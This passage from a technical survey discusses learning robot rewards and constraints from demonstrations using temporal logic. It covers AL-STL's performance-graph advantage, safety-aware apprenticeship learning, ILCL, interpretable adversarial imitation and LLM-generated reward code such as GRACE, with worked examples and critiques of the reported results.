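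PeGLearn's learners outperformed the demonstrator in the MiR100 tests because the program could identify which demonstrations had failed. But ranking the demonstrations has limited benefit, because a ranking gives no reward to a route that isn't among them.

In 2023, Puranic and colleagues added a feedback loop in their AL-STL method. After each round of training, the program rebuilds the reward from the learner's own runs if they are better than its previous trajectories.

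### The loop

The program keeps two stores of trajectories. One, the frontier, holds the best trajectories so far, and the other holds candidates to join it.

1. Copy the demonstrations into the frontier.
2. Run PeGLearn on the frontier to get weights for the specifications, a ranking of the trajectories and a reward for each state they visit. Fit a neural network or another statistical model to these rewards, so that states outside the frontier get a reward too.
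3. Train a policy on this reward. During training, also score each run by its performance-graph advantage (PGA), which measures how strongly and how evenly the run satisfies the specifications. The program can add the PGA to the run's total reward as a bonus or include it in the quantity that the learning algorithm optimises.
4. Empty the candidate store, run the new policy k times and store the runs there.
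5. Compare the average PGA of the two stores. If the candidates have the higher average, pool the stores, keep every trajectory whose PGA is above the frontier's old average, and delete the rest. Otherwise leave the frontier as it is.
6. Stop if the two averages are nearly equal after enough exploration, or after a fixed number of cycles. Otherwise go back to step 2.

For example, suppose the frontier holds three trajectories with PGAs of 1, 2 and 3, and the new runs score 1.5, 3 and 4. The new average of about 2.83 is higher than the old average of 2, so the program keeps every trajectory with a PGA above 2. That leaves one old trajectory, with a PGA of 3, and two new ones, with PGAs of 3 and 4. The next reward comes from these three.

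The program can also compare the stores by their lowest or highest PGA. If it used the highest in this example, it would keep only trajectories with a PGA above 3, and the next reward would come from a single run. The frontier has a maximum size, so when too many trajectories qualify, the program keeps the ones with the highest PGA.

### How PGA scores a run

PGA combines two sums. VS is the total robustness of a trajectory over all the specifications. ES is the total of the gaps in robustness between every pair of specifications, each counted as a positive number. Then

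PGA = VS − λ · ES,

where a person chooses λ, which can be anything from 0 up to but not including 1. In the performance graph of a single trajectory, VS adds up the values of the nodes and ES adds up the labels on the arrows.

Puranic and colleagues use small examples to explain why both sums are necessary. Trajectories with robustness [3, 0, 1] and [2, 1, 1] have the same total, but the second does reasonably well on every specification, while the first only just meets its second one. Minimising the gaps alone would favour [−1, −1, −1], which has no gaps but fails every specification, over [−1, 2, −1], which has large gaps but meets one.

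The paper does not work out the PGA of these trajectories. Here it is for two values of λ.

| Robustness | VS | ES | PGA, λ = 0.3 | PGA, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 0, 1] | 4 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| [2, 1, 1] | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| [−1, −1, −1] | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| [−1, 2, −1] | 0 | 6 | −1.8 | −3.6 |

The order is sensible with λ = 0.3, but with λ = 0.6 the trajectory that fails every specification (−3) ranks above the one that meets a specification (−3.6). Puranic and colleagues included VS to avoid this preference.

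The following derivation is not in the paper either, but it needs only the definition of PGA. Suppose there are n specifications, and the robot improves by δ on the one it already satisfies best. VS goes up by δ. The gap between this specification and each of the other n − 1 also grows by δ, so ES goes up by (n − 1)δ. The change in PGA is therefore

δ(1 − λ(n − 1)),

which is negative once λ exceeds 1/(n − 1). This limit is 0.5 for three specifications and 0.25 for five. For two specifications it is 1, so every permitted λ is safe.

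We can also write PGA as a weighted sum. For three specifications, the weights are 1 − 2λ for the best-satisfied one, 1 for the middle one and 1 + 2λ for the worst. With λ = 0.3 they are 0.4, 1 and 1.6. With λ = 0.6 they are −0.2, 1 and 2.2, so the robot raises its PGA by doing worse on the specification it satisfies best. A run with the highest possible robustness on every specification still has the highest PGA for any λ. The negative weight matters when the specifications conflict or when the learner is still far from that ideal.

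In the 2023 experiments, Puranic and colleagues used λ = 0.9 for tasks with two specifications and λ = 0.3 for opening a door, both within the limit. Puranic's thesis lists λ = 0.5 for two later tasks with three specifications. This is exactly the limit, so improving the best-satisfied specification in those tasks did not change PGA.

Another disadvantage of a low λ is that a learner can make up for breaking a safety rule by doing well elsewhere, because PGA has no separate category for hard specifications. In the previous section, a robot strayed slightly onto the wet floor (−0.1) but did very well on the other two specifications (0.9 each). Its PGA with λ = 0.3 is 1.1, while a robot that meets all three specifications by a modest margin (0.2 each) gets only 0.6. Even with λ at the limit of 0.5, the first robot still scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6.

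PGA helps with the hurried demonstrator from the previous section, whose run had robustness 2 for speed, 1 for reaching the door and 0 for clearance from the wet floor. With λ = 0.3, that run has a PGA of 1.8, while the careful run, with robustness 1, 1 and 2, has a PGA of 3.4. If the careful run replaces the hurried one in the frontier, PeGLearn gives clearance the largest weight, about 0.58, and the careful run then scores 1.58 against 0.64 for the hurried one. But the learner first has to produce a careful run while its reward still favours hurrying.

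### What the improvement proof covers

Puranic and colleagues prove that the frontier's average PGA rises whenever the program updates it. Let the frontier hold f trajectories with average A, and let the c candidates have the higher average A + k. The average of the pooled stores is A + ck/(f + c). The program then deletes some number l of trajectories with a PGA of A or less, which can only raise the average further, to at least

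A + ck/(f + c − l).

In the example with three trajectories in each store, A is 2, k is about 0.83 and the program deletes three of the six. The formula gives a lower bound of 2.83 for the new average, which is 3.33.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that k is positive, meaning the new runs are better on average. Puranic and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "improves the policy and reward in each cycle" as long as the learner keeps exploring. The proof doesn't show this, because it contains nothing about whether training on the new reward leads to better runs. If the runs don't improve, the frontier stays the same and the next cycle begins with the same reward.

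The frontier can also improve by luck. Suppose the policy never changes and each run scores either 1 or 3 at random. The frontier holds two runs with each score, averaging 2, and three of the next four runs score 3. The candidates average 2.5, so the program keeps the five runs that scored 3 and deletes the others. The frontier's average has risen from 2 to 3, but the policy is no better. This can happen in any environment where the same policy gives different results from run to run, as in the robot simulations, where the target moves each time.

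Puranic and colleagues state three assumptions. The first is that the specifications accurately represent the task. This matters more here than it did for a fixed reward. Demonstrations often contain good habits that the specifications omit, such as keeping a parcel upright. A reward built from such demonstrations may preserve some of these habits, but once the learner's own runs have replaced the demonstrations, the method uses only the specifications to choose which runs to keep.

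The second assumption is that the task is possible and that at least one demonstration satisfies every specification, though that demonstration need not be optimal. The third is that the learner never stops exploring. With unlimited time, it would try everything and find the best policy, but Puranic and colleagues set a large, finite number of steps. They also accept that the learner may not reach the highest possible PGA, for example because the specifications conflict.

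In most of the experiments, they replaced the whole frontier with the latest candidates instead of merging the two stores. They treat this as a special case of the proof. The guarantee is then only that the new frontier is better than the old one if the new runs are better than the old ones.

### Four tasks for robot arms

The main experiments used four simulated tasks. In three of them, a Panda arm, a common research robot, had to reach a target, place a cube or open a door. In the fourth, a surgical robot had to reach a needle. The targets changed from run to run. Each task had five demonstrations.

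| Task | Specifications | Cycles | Training steps | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | get within 0.2 of it, in time | 5 | 200,000 | over 99% |
| Reach a needle | get within 0.025 of it, in time | 5 | 250,000 | over 99% |
| Place a cube | get the cube within 0.05 of its target, in time | 5 | 10 million | 96% |
| Open a door | reach the handle, turn the hinge by 0.3 radians | 25 | 5 million | 100% |

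The last two figures each come from 100 test runs. Only four of the five cube demonstrations and three of the five door demonstrations succeeded, so the learner did better than its demonstrations. For the door, which Puranic and colleagues considered harder, the program used the full merging rule with up to 20 trajectories in each store. Training took 6.5 hours for the door and almost 11 for the cube.

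The specifications for the cube define only where it should end up and by when. The learner had to work out from the demonstrations and its own attempts that it should reach for the cube, grip it and carry it. The arm picked the cube up when the target was above the table, but pushed or dragged it when the target was on the table. Puranic and colleagues call this a remarkable finding and suggest that the method may discover acceptable behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

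Pushing satisfies both specifications and may be the more sensible way to move a cube across a table. If the object were a full cup or the table scratched easily, allowing the learner to push would be a fault. The loop can't distinguish these cases, because both specifications are only about the cube's position and the time.

The paper presents subgoals that depend on each other in time as the main difficulty for apprenticeship learning, but these tasks hardly test that. None of the specifications states an order. The arm has to reach the door handle before it can turn the hinge, but physics already enforces that order. The robot's state also includes the relevant information about its progress, such as where the cube is. The parcel robot would be a harder test because it has to leave the same square in different directions at different times, and the learned reward in these experiments depends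 only on the current state.

The appendix adds a simpler test on the two FrozenLake grids, with five hand-made demonstrations of varying quality. The learner reached the goal every time. The weights started uneven because the demonstrations were better on some specifications than on others. Over the cycles, all three weights moved to one third, as they should when every run has the same high robustness on every specification.

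### Five demonstrations or a hundred

The main claim is that AL-STL needs far fewer demonstrations than other methods. Puranic and colleagues compare it with IRL and methods that copy the demonstrator.

| Task | AL-STL | IRL | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Reach a needle | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Place a cube | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Open a door | 5 | 16 | 100 |

The demonstration counts for the other methods appear to come from the papers that introduced or tested them. Those researchers may have used more demonstrations than the methods needed. For reaching a target, for example, the source study gave every method 50. The evidence is better for the needle task, because the competing method's success rate dropped sharply when its developers cut the number of demonstrations to 10.

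The figure of 16 for IRL is also the top of a range. OPIRL, a recent IRL method, used between 4 and 16 demonstrations for both the cube and the door. With 4, its training on the door was much less stable, but Puranic and colleagues still count it as completing the task. Those 4 demonstrations are one fewer than AL-STL used, and OPIRL had no specifications.

Puranic and colleagues presented a revised version at the robotics conference IROS in October 2024. They write that the competing methods for the cube and the door ran under "identical training conditions". This suggests that they ran these methods themselves, but the numbers of demonstrations are the same as in 2023 and they report no new success rates for the competing methods.

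Counts like these can change a lot with the set-up, even within one research group. Maximum causal entropy IRL had 150 and 800 demonstrations on the two FrozenLake grids in 2021, but Puranic and colleagues report its minimum as 50 and 300 in the 2023 appendix. Both pairs are far above five, so the direction of the result is probably right for these grids, but ratios such as "ten times fewer" are not reliable.

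As in the 2021 comparison, the specifications also give AL-STL more information than its competitors have. One comparison in the appendix partly addresses this. Zhou and Li's method for safe apprenticeship learning also uses temporal logic specifications but infers its reward by IRL, and it used more than 1,000 demonstrations on the larger FrozenLake grid. Puranic and colleagues conclude that how a program infers the reward makes a big difference. That seems fair, though Zhou and Li used a different logic and again may not have tried to minimize the number of demonstrations.

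For the robot arms, Puranic and colleagues recorded demonstrations from trained agents rather than people. They trained an agent for each task on a detailed expert reward that they had written or borrowed. This is a convenient way to get data, but each test therefore started with the kind of reward that apprenticeship learning is supposed to make unnecessary. The tests also don't show how well the loop would work with five demonstrations from a person, who might hesitate, change their mind or do the task differently each time.

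### Safety costs in the later tasks

In the 2024 version, Puranic and colleagues replaced the two reaching tasks with two that involve hazards. In the first, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal while avoiding eight randomly placed hazards. In the second, an arm on a wheeled base had to close a drawer while staying out of a danger zone. Each task had three specifications, for the goal, safety and time.

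The wheeled robot reached its goal in 98% of tests, with a mean cost of 28%, where the cost counts contact with hazards. The paper reports that this matched both learners with expert-designed rewards and a recent imitation method, using a fifth as many demonstrations and half as many training steps. The drawer task had a success rate of 100% and a mean cost of 19%, similar to the results from expert rewards.

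The safety specification required the cost to stay below 1 at all times, and Puranic explains in his thesis that crossing a hazard has a cost of 1. Every drawer test counted as a success even though the mean cost was above zero, so "success" here means finishing the task, whether or not the robot stayed safe. Puranic notes that some hazards in the navigation task may have been unavoidable because the layouts were random. But PGA also lets a learner trade safety for speed or progress towards the goal, and the experiments don't show how much of the cost is due to such trade-offs.

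The 2021 method ended a run as soon as the learner broke a hard specification. That rule would have guarded against such trades and would be worth testing in this loop, perhaps with a second rule that only runs satisfying every hard specification can enter the frontier.

### Which part makes the difference

The 2023 paper, its appendix, the 2024 version and Puranic's thesis include no ablation, a test that removes one part of a method and measures how much worse it does. The success rates therefore reflect the whole method, including PeGLearn, PGA, the updated rewards, the demonstrations and the underlying learning algorithm. For the reaching and cube tasks, that algorithm also used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the robot ended up. This helps a learner make progress from its failures with or without demonstrations.

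The most direct test of the loop would be to keep the first reward fixed and train for the same number of steps. Another useful test would be to train on PGA alone, without demonstrations. If that worked almost as well, the small number of demonstrations would be much less impressive.

In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a small drone and a Panda arm from STL formulas alone. Their program calculates through a simulator how a small change in each action would change the robustness of the whole run, so it can learn how to improve even from a failed run. It trains 64 policies together, and those that behave alike share what they learn. Another term in the calculation pushes the policies apart so that they try different behaviors.

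Unlike the robot-arm tasks in AL-STL, one drone task had an explicit order. The drone had to hover in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within the next two seconds and then return home, without entering the second region too early. The new method succeeded in 88% of tests on average. Two standard learning algorithms with detailed, hand-shaped rewards never succeeded, and a third succeeded in 0.02% of tests.

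Zheng and colleagues also ran ablations. Replacing robustness with the hand-shaped reward, while keeping the training procedure, cut success on the hovering task from 88% to 45%. Using one policy instead of 64 cut it to zero. The formula therefore helped a lot, but only when combined with a good way to explore.

Their results were much weaker when the robot had to hit or move things. In simulated tests, the drone returned a ball to a target 11% of the time and removed two of five pillars from under a plate without upsetting it 5% of the time. A real drone succeeded in 37 of 60 attempts at a simpler task, in which a signal indicated which region to avoid at first and enter later, but it met the success criterion for the ball task in only one of 60. A few demonstrations might help most with hitting and moving tasks, because the learner rarely makes a good hit by chance.

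According to *Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, when rewards come from an LTL formula's automaton, the learner has more trouble finding the states that earn a reward as the task gets longer.

None of this shows how much the demonstrations contributed to AL-STL. The tasks are different, and Zheng and colleagues' method requires a simulator that supports those calculations, while AL-STL works with ordinary simulators. But given their results, the obvious missing comparison is a test of AL-STL without demonstrations.

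### Repairing the demonstrations first

A follow-up from April 2026, *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, instead corrects bad demonstrations before building a reward from them.

A person writes the task as a temporal behavior tree, which has STL formulas at its leaves and joins them with instructions such as "do these in sequence", "do at least two of these three" or "if this fails, try that". For each demonstration that violates the tree, the program looks for the nearest trajectory that satisfies it, measured by the sum of the distances between the old and new positions at each time step. The robot must also be able to follow the new trajectory, according to a simplified model of its movement.

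Suppose the parcel robot goes from the start to the shelf, over the wet floor and to the door. The repaired run goes from the start to the shelf, back to the start and to the door. Only the third position has changed, by two squares.

An exact search takes too long for larger problems, mostly because of the choices the tree leaves open, such as which two of three goals to visit and when. The program therefore makes these choices in advance, picking the option that the demonstration comes closest to satisfying. If no repair is possible with those choices, it tries others until it runs out of time. A repaired run must have the same number of steps as the original, so the program cannot repair a run in which the robot went straight from the start to the door in one move and never fetched the parcel.

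The repaired runs then guide training through potential shaping, the technique described in the first section, whose extra rewards cancel over a whole run. A position gets a high potential if it is close to a position in the repaired runs, and a penalty if it is further away than a set distance. The main reward comes from the robustness of the learner's own run.

This avoids the problem with the six-move detour. If every demonstration takes the detour, the extra rewards make the learner explore the detour first, which may delay finding the two-move route. But these rewards cancel out, so they don't make the detour worth more overall, and the learner has no reason to abandon the two-move route after finding it.

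The paper reports that, on continuous tasks where one or more robots had to reach goals and avoid obstacles, learners trained this way matched or outperformed those with expert-designed rewards and had markedly lower obstacle costs. The paper's claim that the guidance is independent of how a particular robot moves is true of the potentials, which use only positions, but the repair step still needs a model of the robot's movement.

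## Correcting the specification with the learner's own mistakes

AL-STL treats the learner's best runs, ranked by PGA, as new demonstrations. Several other methods use the learner's runs as examples of what not to do. They train a learner on the current explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour, look for runs that depart from the demonstrations, and use them as evidence against the explanation.

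Suppose a program infers from the parcel robot's demonstrations that the task is "reach the door and stay off the wet floor". A learner trained on this specification goes straight to the door in one move. The demonstrator took three moves, so the inferred specification must be incomplete. The program then searches for a rule that the demonstrations follow and the one-move run breaks, such as "stay away from the door until you have the parcel".

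Chou and colleagues use similar reasoning when they search for lower-cost runs, but they use a cost limit to decide which runs count as failures. A program that instead counts every departure from the demonstrations as a mistake may add unintended rules, because the learner may have found another acceptable way to do the task.

### A safety check inside the classic loop

In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), a person defines what counts as a mistake by writing a safety rule in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can limit the probability of an event. Under one such rule, the robot may have at most a 20% chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps.

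The correction was meant to fix a problem with demonstrations that show only successes. On an 8-by-8 grid where 20% of moves went in a random direction, the demonstrator's own policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe square, but none of the 10,000 recorded runs entered one. From these runs, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned to assign a high reward to the goal and almost the same reward to the unsafe squares as to their neighbours. The resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe square.

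Zhou and Li's version adds a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of breaking the rule from a model of the environment.

1. Start with any policy that satisfies the rule, such as standing still, and put it in a store of safe policies. Run the classic loop to get a first candidate.
2. Check the candidate. If it is safe, add it to the store, or return it if its feature averages are also within ε of the demonstrator's.
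3. If it is unsafe, find a counterexample, which is the smallest set of unsafe runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. With a limit of 5% and unsafe runs that have probabilities of 4%, 3% and 1%, the first two are enough.
4. Choose new reward weights, train a new candidate on them and go back to step 2.

The new weights w have to separate the demonstrator from the safe policies, as in the classic loop, and also separate the safe policies from the counterexamples. They maximise the smallest value of

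w · [k(μ_E − μ(π)) + (1 − k)(μ(π′) − μ_cex)],

where π and π′ can be any safe policies in the store, μ_cex holds the feature averages of a counterexample, and k is between 0 and 1. With k = 1, this is the classic loop. Whenever a candidate is unsafe, the program lowers k, which gives safety more weight. In the experiments, k went from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and so on. If a candidate passes at 0.25, that value becomes the new lower limit, and the program tries 1 again, then 0.625. When k gets very close to the lower limit without a new success, the program returns the safe policy that is closest to the demonstrator.

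Zhou and Li prove that the loop ends and that the final policy satisfies the rule. The final policy is also at least as close to the demonstrator as the starting policy was, though this is a weak guarantee if the starting policy stands still. On the grid, limits of 20% and 5% led to policies with a 19.0% and a 4.2% chance of entering an unsafe square, both safer than the demonstrator.

They also tested the loop on two simulated control problems, with 2,000 safe demonstrations for each. In cart-pole, the learner had to balance a pole for up to 200 steps without letting it lean too far while the cart was off-centre. In Mountain Car, it had to reach the top within 66 steps and obey speed limits near both edges.

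| Policy | Cart-pole: chance of breaking the rule | Cart-pole: average steps balanced | Mountain Car: chance of breaking the rule | Mountain Car: average steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic loop | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| Limit of 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | never arrives |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 | not tested | not tested |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | never arrives |

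The safest cart-pole policy lets the pole fall, so the cart never leaves the centre. The strict limits therefore greatly reduced performance, while the looser ones removed much of the risk with a moderate loss of performance.

Zhou and Li measured the number of steps in the simulator itself, but they calculated the probabilities in the table from models built from sampled data, because they did not know the exact dynamics of either problem. The guarantee therefore covers the models, and the real chance of breaking the rule could be higher if a model is inaccurate. Checking also gets slower as the model grows. The main calculations in one round took about 1.4 seconds for a grid with 64 states and almost a minute for one with 4,096.

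In this method, the learner's mistakes change only the reward. If the person forgot to mark a square as unsafe, a policy that crosses it passes every check.

### Inferring what the demonstrator was avoiding

A program can also infer the rule itself if it knows the reward for the task. When a demonstrator passes up a route with a higher reward, that route probably breaks a rule. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Konwoo Kim (not the Kim discussed in the first section), Swamy and colleagues (2023) turn this reasoning into a game. One player looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The other looks for the constraint that most penalises the policies found so far relative to the demonstrator.

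At least one constraint found in this way provably leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the demonstrator and breaks the true constraint at most slightly more than the demonstrator does. This gap shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that the candidates form a convex set (any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate).

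The result applies to the policy and does not guarantee that the program will find the true constraint, because two constraints that differ only in places the demonstrator never visits fit the data equally well. Kim and colleagues also warn that the second player can do well by forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do, which produces a constraint that is useless for a new task. To address this, they collect demonstrations of several tasks with different rewards but the same constraint, so that together the demonstrators visit more of the permitted states.

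### ILCL: the constraint becomes a formula

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), short for inverse logic-constraint learning, uses the same kind of game with temporal logic formulas. The learner is given the reward for the task and has to infer the rule that the demonstrator followed while earning it.

In each round, the program looks for a formula φ with a high fitness score,

F(φ) = (share of the learner's runs that violate φ) × (1 if every demonstration satisfies φ, otherwise 0).

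If 60 of the learner's 100 runs go to the door without the parcel, "parcel before door" scores 0.6. A formula that 90 of the runs violate scores 0.9 if every demonstration satisfies it, but zero if even one demonstration violates it. Unlike Shah and colleagues' method, ILCL would therefore reject the true formula because of a single careless demonstration.

Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's program, ILCL searches formula trees with a genetic algorithm. The nodes of a tree are operators and basic statements, such as "distance to red > 0.2", that each compare one measurement with a threshold. The search starts from simple trees built with "next", "eventually", "always", "until" and "release". "φ releases ψ" means that ψ must hold up to and including the moment when φ first holds, or forever if φ never does. One of the experiments has 22 measurements, which would give 4,004 such trees, so ILCL uses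 only a sample of the measurements.

The program can swap branches, replace or remove a node, or insert an operator above a node. A numerical search finds the thresholds that give each tree the best fitness. The formulas from earlier rounds go back into the starting population.

When the program selects formulas to build on, it subtracts a penalty for size:

F(φ) − ζ · F̄ · (n − 2)²,

where n is the number of nodes, F̄ is the average fitness of the current formulas and ζ is a constant that a person sets. With ζ = 0.01 and F̄ = 0.5, a tree with 5 nodes loses 0.045 and one with 10 nodes loses 0.32. Multiplying by the average fitness keeps the penalty small while all the formulas are still poor.

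### Spreading the cost of a violation

The learner then trains on the task reward under the new formula, in the product of the environment and the formula's automaton. But the program can only judge a whole run, and the learner needs to know which steps to avoid. ILCL first gives each run a cost. A run that satisfies the formula costs 0. A run that violates it costs

α + (1 − α) · min(v, Υ)/Υ,

where v is the distance of its robustness below zero, Υ caps the effect of very large violations, and α sets the minimum cost of any violation. With α = 0.5 and Υ = 1, a run with robustness −0.2 costs 0.6.

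The program assigns this cost to every step of the run. For each action, it then averages the costs of all stored runs that took that action in the same state and with the automaton in the same state. Suppose the parcel robot has ten stored runs. In four, it goes east from the start without the parcel, and each run has a cost of 0.6. In the other six, it goes north first, and one of these runs later crosses the wet floor and also has a cost of 0.6. The average cost is then 0.6 for going east without the parcel and 0.1 for going north. The correct first move still receives part of the cost of the later mistake, but the difference is clear enough to learn from.

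Training multiplies these costs by a factor λ and subtracts them from the reward. λ rises whenever the average cost is above a limit, which Cho and colleagues set so low that one violation in a batch of runs exceeds it.

### When correct runs count as mistakes

After training, the program collects runs that satisfy the current formula and adds them to the learner's earlier runs. It treats all of them as negative examples for the next formula, including any that the demonstrator would have accepted.

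For example, suppose the store holds 100 demonstrations that go straight to the door. The program finds the true formula, and the learner then produces 100 correct runs. In the next round, the true formula scores only 0.5, because all 200 runs satisfy it but the learner's 100 are treated as negative examples. A stricter formula might also require the robot to reach the door within three moves. If every demonstration meets this requirement and 20 of the learner's runs don't, the stricter formula scores 0.6. The penalty for size may cancel this advantage, but isn't guaranteed to.

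As a final safeguard, the program compares the policies from all the rounds and returns the formula whose policy chooses actions closest to the demonstrator's. Cho and colleagues do this because they find that the game often ends with a formula that isn't the best one. They cite Kim and colleagues for the proof that the game converges, but that proof requires a convex set of constraints. Formulas do not form a convex set, since there is no formula halfway between "parcel before door" and "never be on the wet floor".

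### ILCL's results

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | larger maps with different regions |
| Navigation 2 | visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | larger maps with different regions |
| Wiping | press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | wavy surfaces |
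| Peg in a shallow hole | keep the peg in contact with the hole once it tilts far enough, and with the gripper until it is fully in | 100 | holes tilted by 45° or 90° either way, against at most 10° in training |

They compared ILCL with three programs that learn numerical constraints, including the one by Kim and colleagues, and with two forms of adversarial imitation, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL. In adversarial imitation, a neural network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and its output serves as the reward. Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL also divide a task into stages.

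In the training settings, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task and earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. On the first navigation task its violation rate was 32.5%, which the paper describes as 50.4% lower than that of Hier-AIRL, the best competitor. Some of the constraint learners earned high rewards because they ignored the rule.

Cho and colleagues kept the learned constraints and trained new policies for the new settings. ILCL again had the lowest violation rates. Every competitor broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except Hier-AIRL on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the starting point.

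None of the five competing programs infers a temporal formula, which put them at a disadvantage. The three numerical constraint learners, for example, evaluate each state and action separately, so they cannot express "avoid blue until reaching green". The comparison therefore does not show whether ILCL's search for a formula is better than earlier ones. Cho and colleagues also gave every method the measurements that appear in the true rule.

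On the peg task, ILCL itself broke the rule in 63.3% of runs in the new settings. Cho and colleagues give two reasons. A run counts as a violation even if it breaks the rule for a single step, and the violations were small on average. The training method also weighs violations against reward, so in an unfamiliar setting the learner may accept some violations to earn more reward.

Another test supports the second reason. For one learned formula per task, Cho and colleagues collected 1,000 runs that fully satisfied the formula and checked them against the true rule. The violation rates for the four tasks, in the order of the table, were 1.3%, 18.5%, 0% and 11.2%. The peg formula therefore accounts for far less than the full 63.3% violation rate, and most of the rest probably came from training. This split is inexact because the 63.3% covers several learned formulas and the 11.2% covers only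 one.

The formula for the first navigation task is close to the truth. It requires the robot to stay at least 0.205 from red and 0.267 from blue, where the true distances are 0.2 and 0.25. It is slightly too lenient about green, which the robot counts as having reached within 0.081 instead of 0.08. The 18.5% is for the visiting-order task, whose formula the next section examines. The peg formula also requires the peg's tilt to lie between 34.68° and 39.44° at some moment. The true rule has no upper limit, so the one in the formula may come from a habit of the demonstrator.

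Cho and colleagues also used a rule learned in simulation to train a real Panda arm. The arm inserted the peg into holes tilted at 90°, 60° and −25° and kept the required contact. Each hole needed a new policy, which took 4 hours of training and up to 10,000 steps on the real robot. Cho and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations and do not report a success rate.

### Training a formula and a policy against each other

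ILCL needs to know the task reward. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does not, and infers the whole task as an STL formula. The method has two neural networks. The inference network represents a formula and outputs the approximate robustness of a run. The policy network chooses actions and has a memory of earlier states.

1. If there are no examples of bad behaviour, generate some with a random policy.
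2. Train the inference network to find a formula that the demonstrations satisfy and the bad runs violate.
3. Train the policy network to make its runs satisfy this formula as strongly as possible.
4. Label the new runs as bad, add them to the data and go back to step 2. Stop when no formula can separate the learner's runs from the demonstrations without error.

The training in step 2 favours short formulas and a wide gap in robustness between good and bad runs. Step 3 uses a known model of how the robot moves, along with recorded movements of anything else in the scene, so the learner does not have to practise in the real environment.

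In the first of two case studies, a wheeled robot had to go to region A or B and then to region C, while avoiding an obstacle. There were 300 demonstrations and no examples of bad behaviour. After four rounds, the program returned

(F_[2,14] d_A < 1.5 ∨ F_[4,12] d_B < 0.86) ∧ F_[12,20] d_C < 0.69,

where d_A is the distance to the centre of region A, and the numbers in brackets are time steps. The learner did the task successfully and always went through B.

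The formula leaves out the obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that the program could separate the two sets of runs without it and that the training favours simple formulas. The omission is serious for anyone reusing the formula, because if the obstacle were moved, nothing in the formula would train a policy to avoid it. The formula also doesn't strictly enforce the order of A and C, because their time windows overlap. A robot fast enough to reach C at step 12 and A at step 14 would satisfy it.

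The second case study is a better example of learning from mistakes. A car approaches a pedestrian crossing in fog, next to another car that blocks its view. It has to work out from the other car's braking whether someone is crossing. Half of the 800 simulated runs in the data were bad, meaning that the car either failed to slow down for a pedestrian or stopped when nobody was there.

After one round, the learner drove so fast that it came to a stop far ahead of the other car. Liu and colleagues call this dangerous, and no run in the original data showed it. Once these runs had joined the bad examples, the program added a rule that the car's speed must stay below 5.55 between steps 24 and 46. The final formula, after three rounds, has two cases:

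- the other car's speed stays above 2.35 during steps 45 to 47, and the learner's car keeps moving
- the other car's speed falls below 2.94 at some point during steps 42 to 55, and the learner's car comes to a stop.

In every recorded run, exactly one of the two conditions on the other car was true. But if that car slowed to a steady 2.5, both would be true, and the formula would allow the learner to drive on. Someone reading the formula can find this gap before anyone uses the policy, which would be much harder with a reward stored in a neural network.

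People can also edit the formula. Liu and colleagues added a speed limit of 10 by hand, then lowered it to 4 to represent roadworks, although the demonstrator had driven faster. After more training, the car obeyed the new limit and the learned rules. For both case studies, they present sample trajectories but no success rates, and they note that their search for a formula takes a lot of computation when the inference network is large.

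### Writing the reward as a program

A reward can also be a short computer program. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), an engineer writes most of the program and leaves gaps for the numbers, such as the reward for picking up a key. A learning algorithm then fills the gaps so that the best runs under the reward are hard to distinguish from the demonstrations. If picking up the key adds 1 to the reward and dropping it subtracts only 0.5, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating the two actions. The engineer can add constraints on the numbers to prevent this.

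Large language models can now write the whole program. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a system called Eureka writes rewards from a task description and the environment's source code, then improves them using statistics from training. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

*GRACE* ("generating rewards as code"; Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) starts from demonstrations instead, and uses neither a description of the environment nor its source code. It searches in three phases.

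1. A language model looks at some of the demonstrations and writes a set of reward functions in Python.
2. The program picks a reward function, with better ones more likely to be chosen, and shows the model its code along with states that it scored badly. The model writes a corrected version. The program keeps the best functions and repeats this for up to 100 generations.
3. A learner trains on the best reward for a limited time. Its runs join the negative examples, and the search continues.

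The fitness of a reward r is the average of ln D over the demonstrator's states plus the average of ln(1 − D) over the negative states, where

D = eʳ / (eʳ + π(a|s))

and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy takes the action in question. D is close to 1 for a high reward and close to 0 for a low one, so a good function gives high rewards to the demonstrator's states and low rewards to the others. If a reward passes this test but the learner still makes little progress, the program asks the model to reshape the reward so that it rises steadily along the demonstrations.

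### What GRACE achieved

BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". GRACE learned from 8 demonstrations per level, while GAIL, the original form of adversarial imitation, learned from 2,000. A third learner trained on the true reward, which it received only on success. The table gives success rates on some of the 20 levels and on a combined test.

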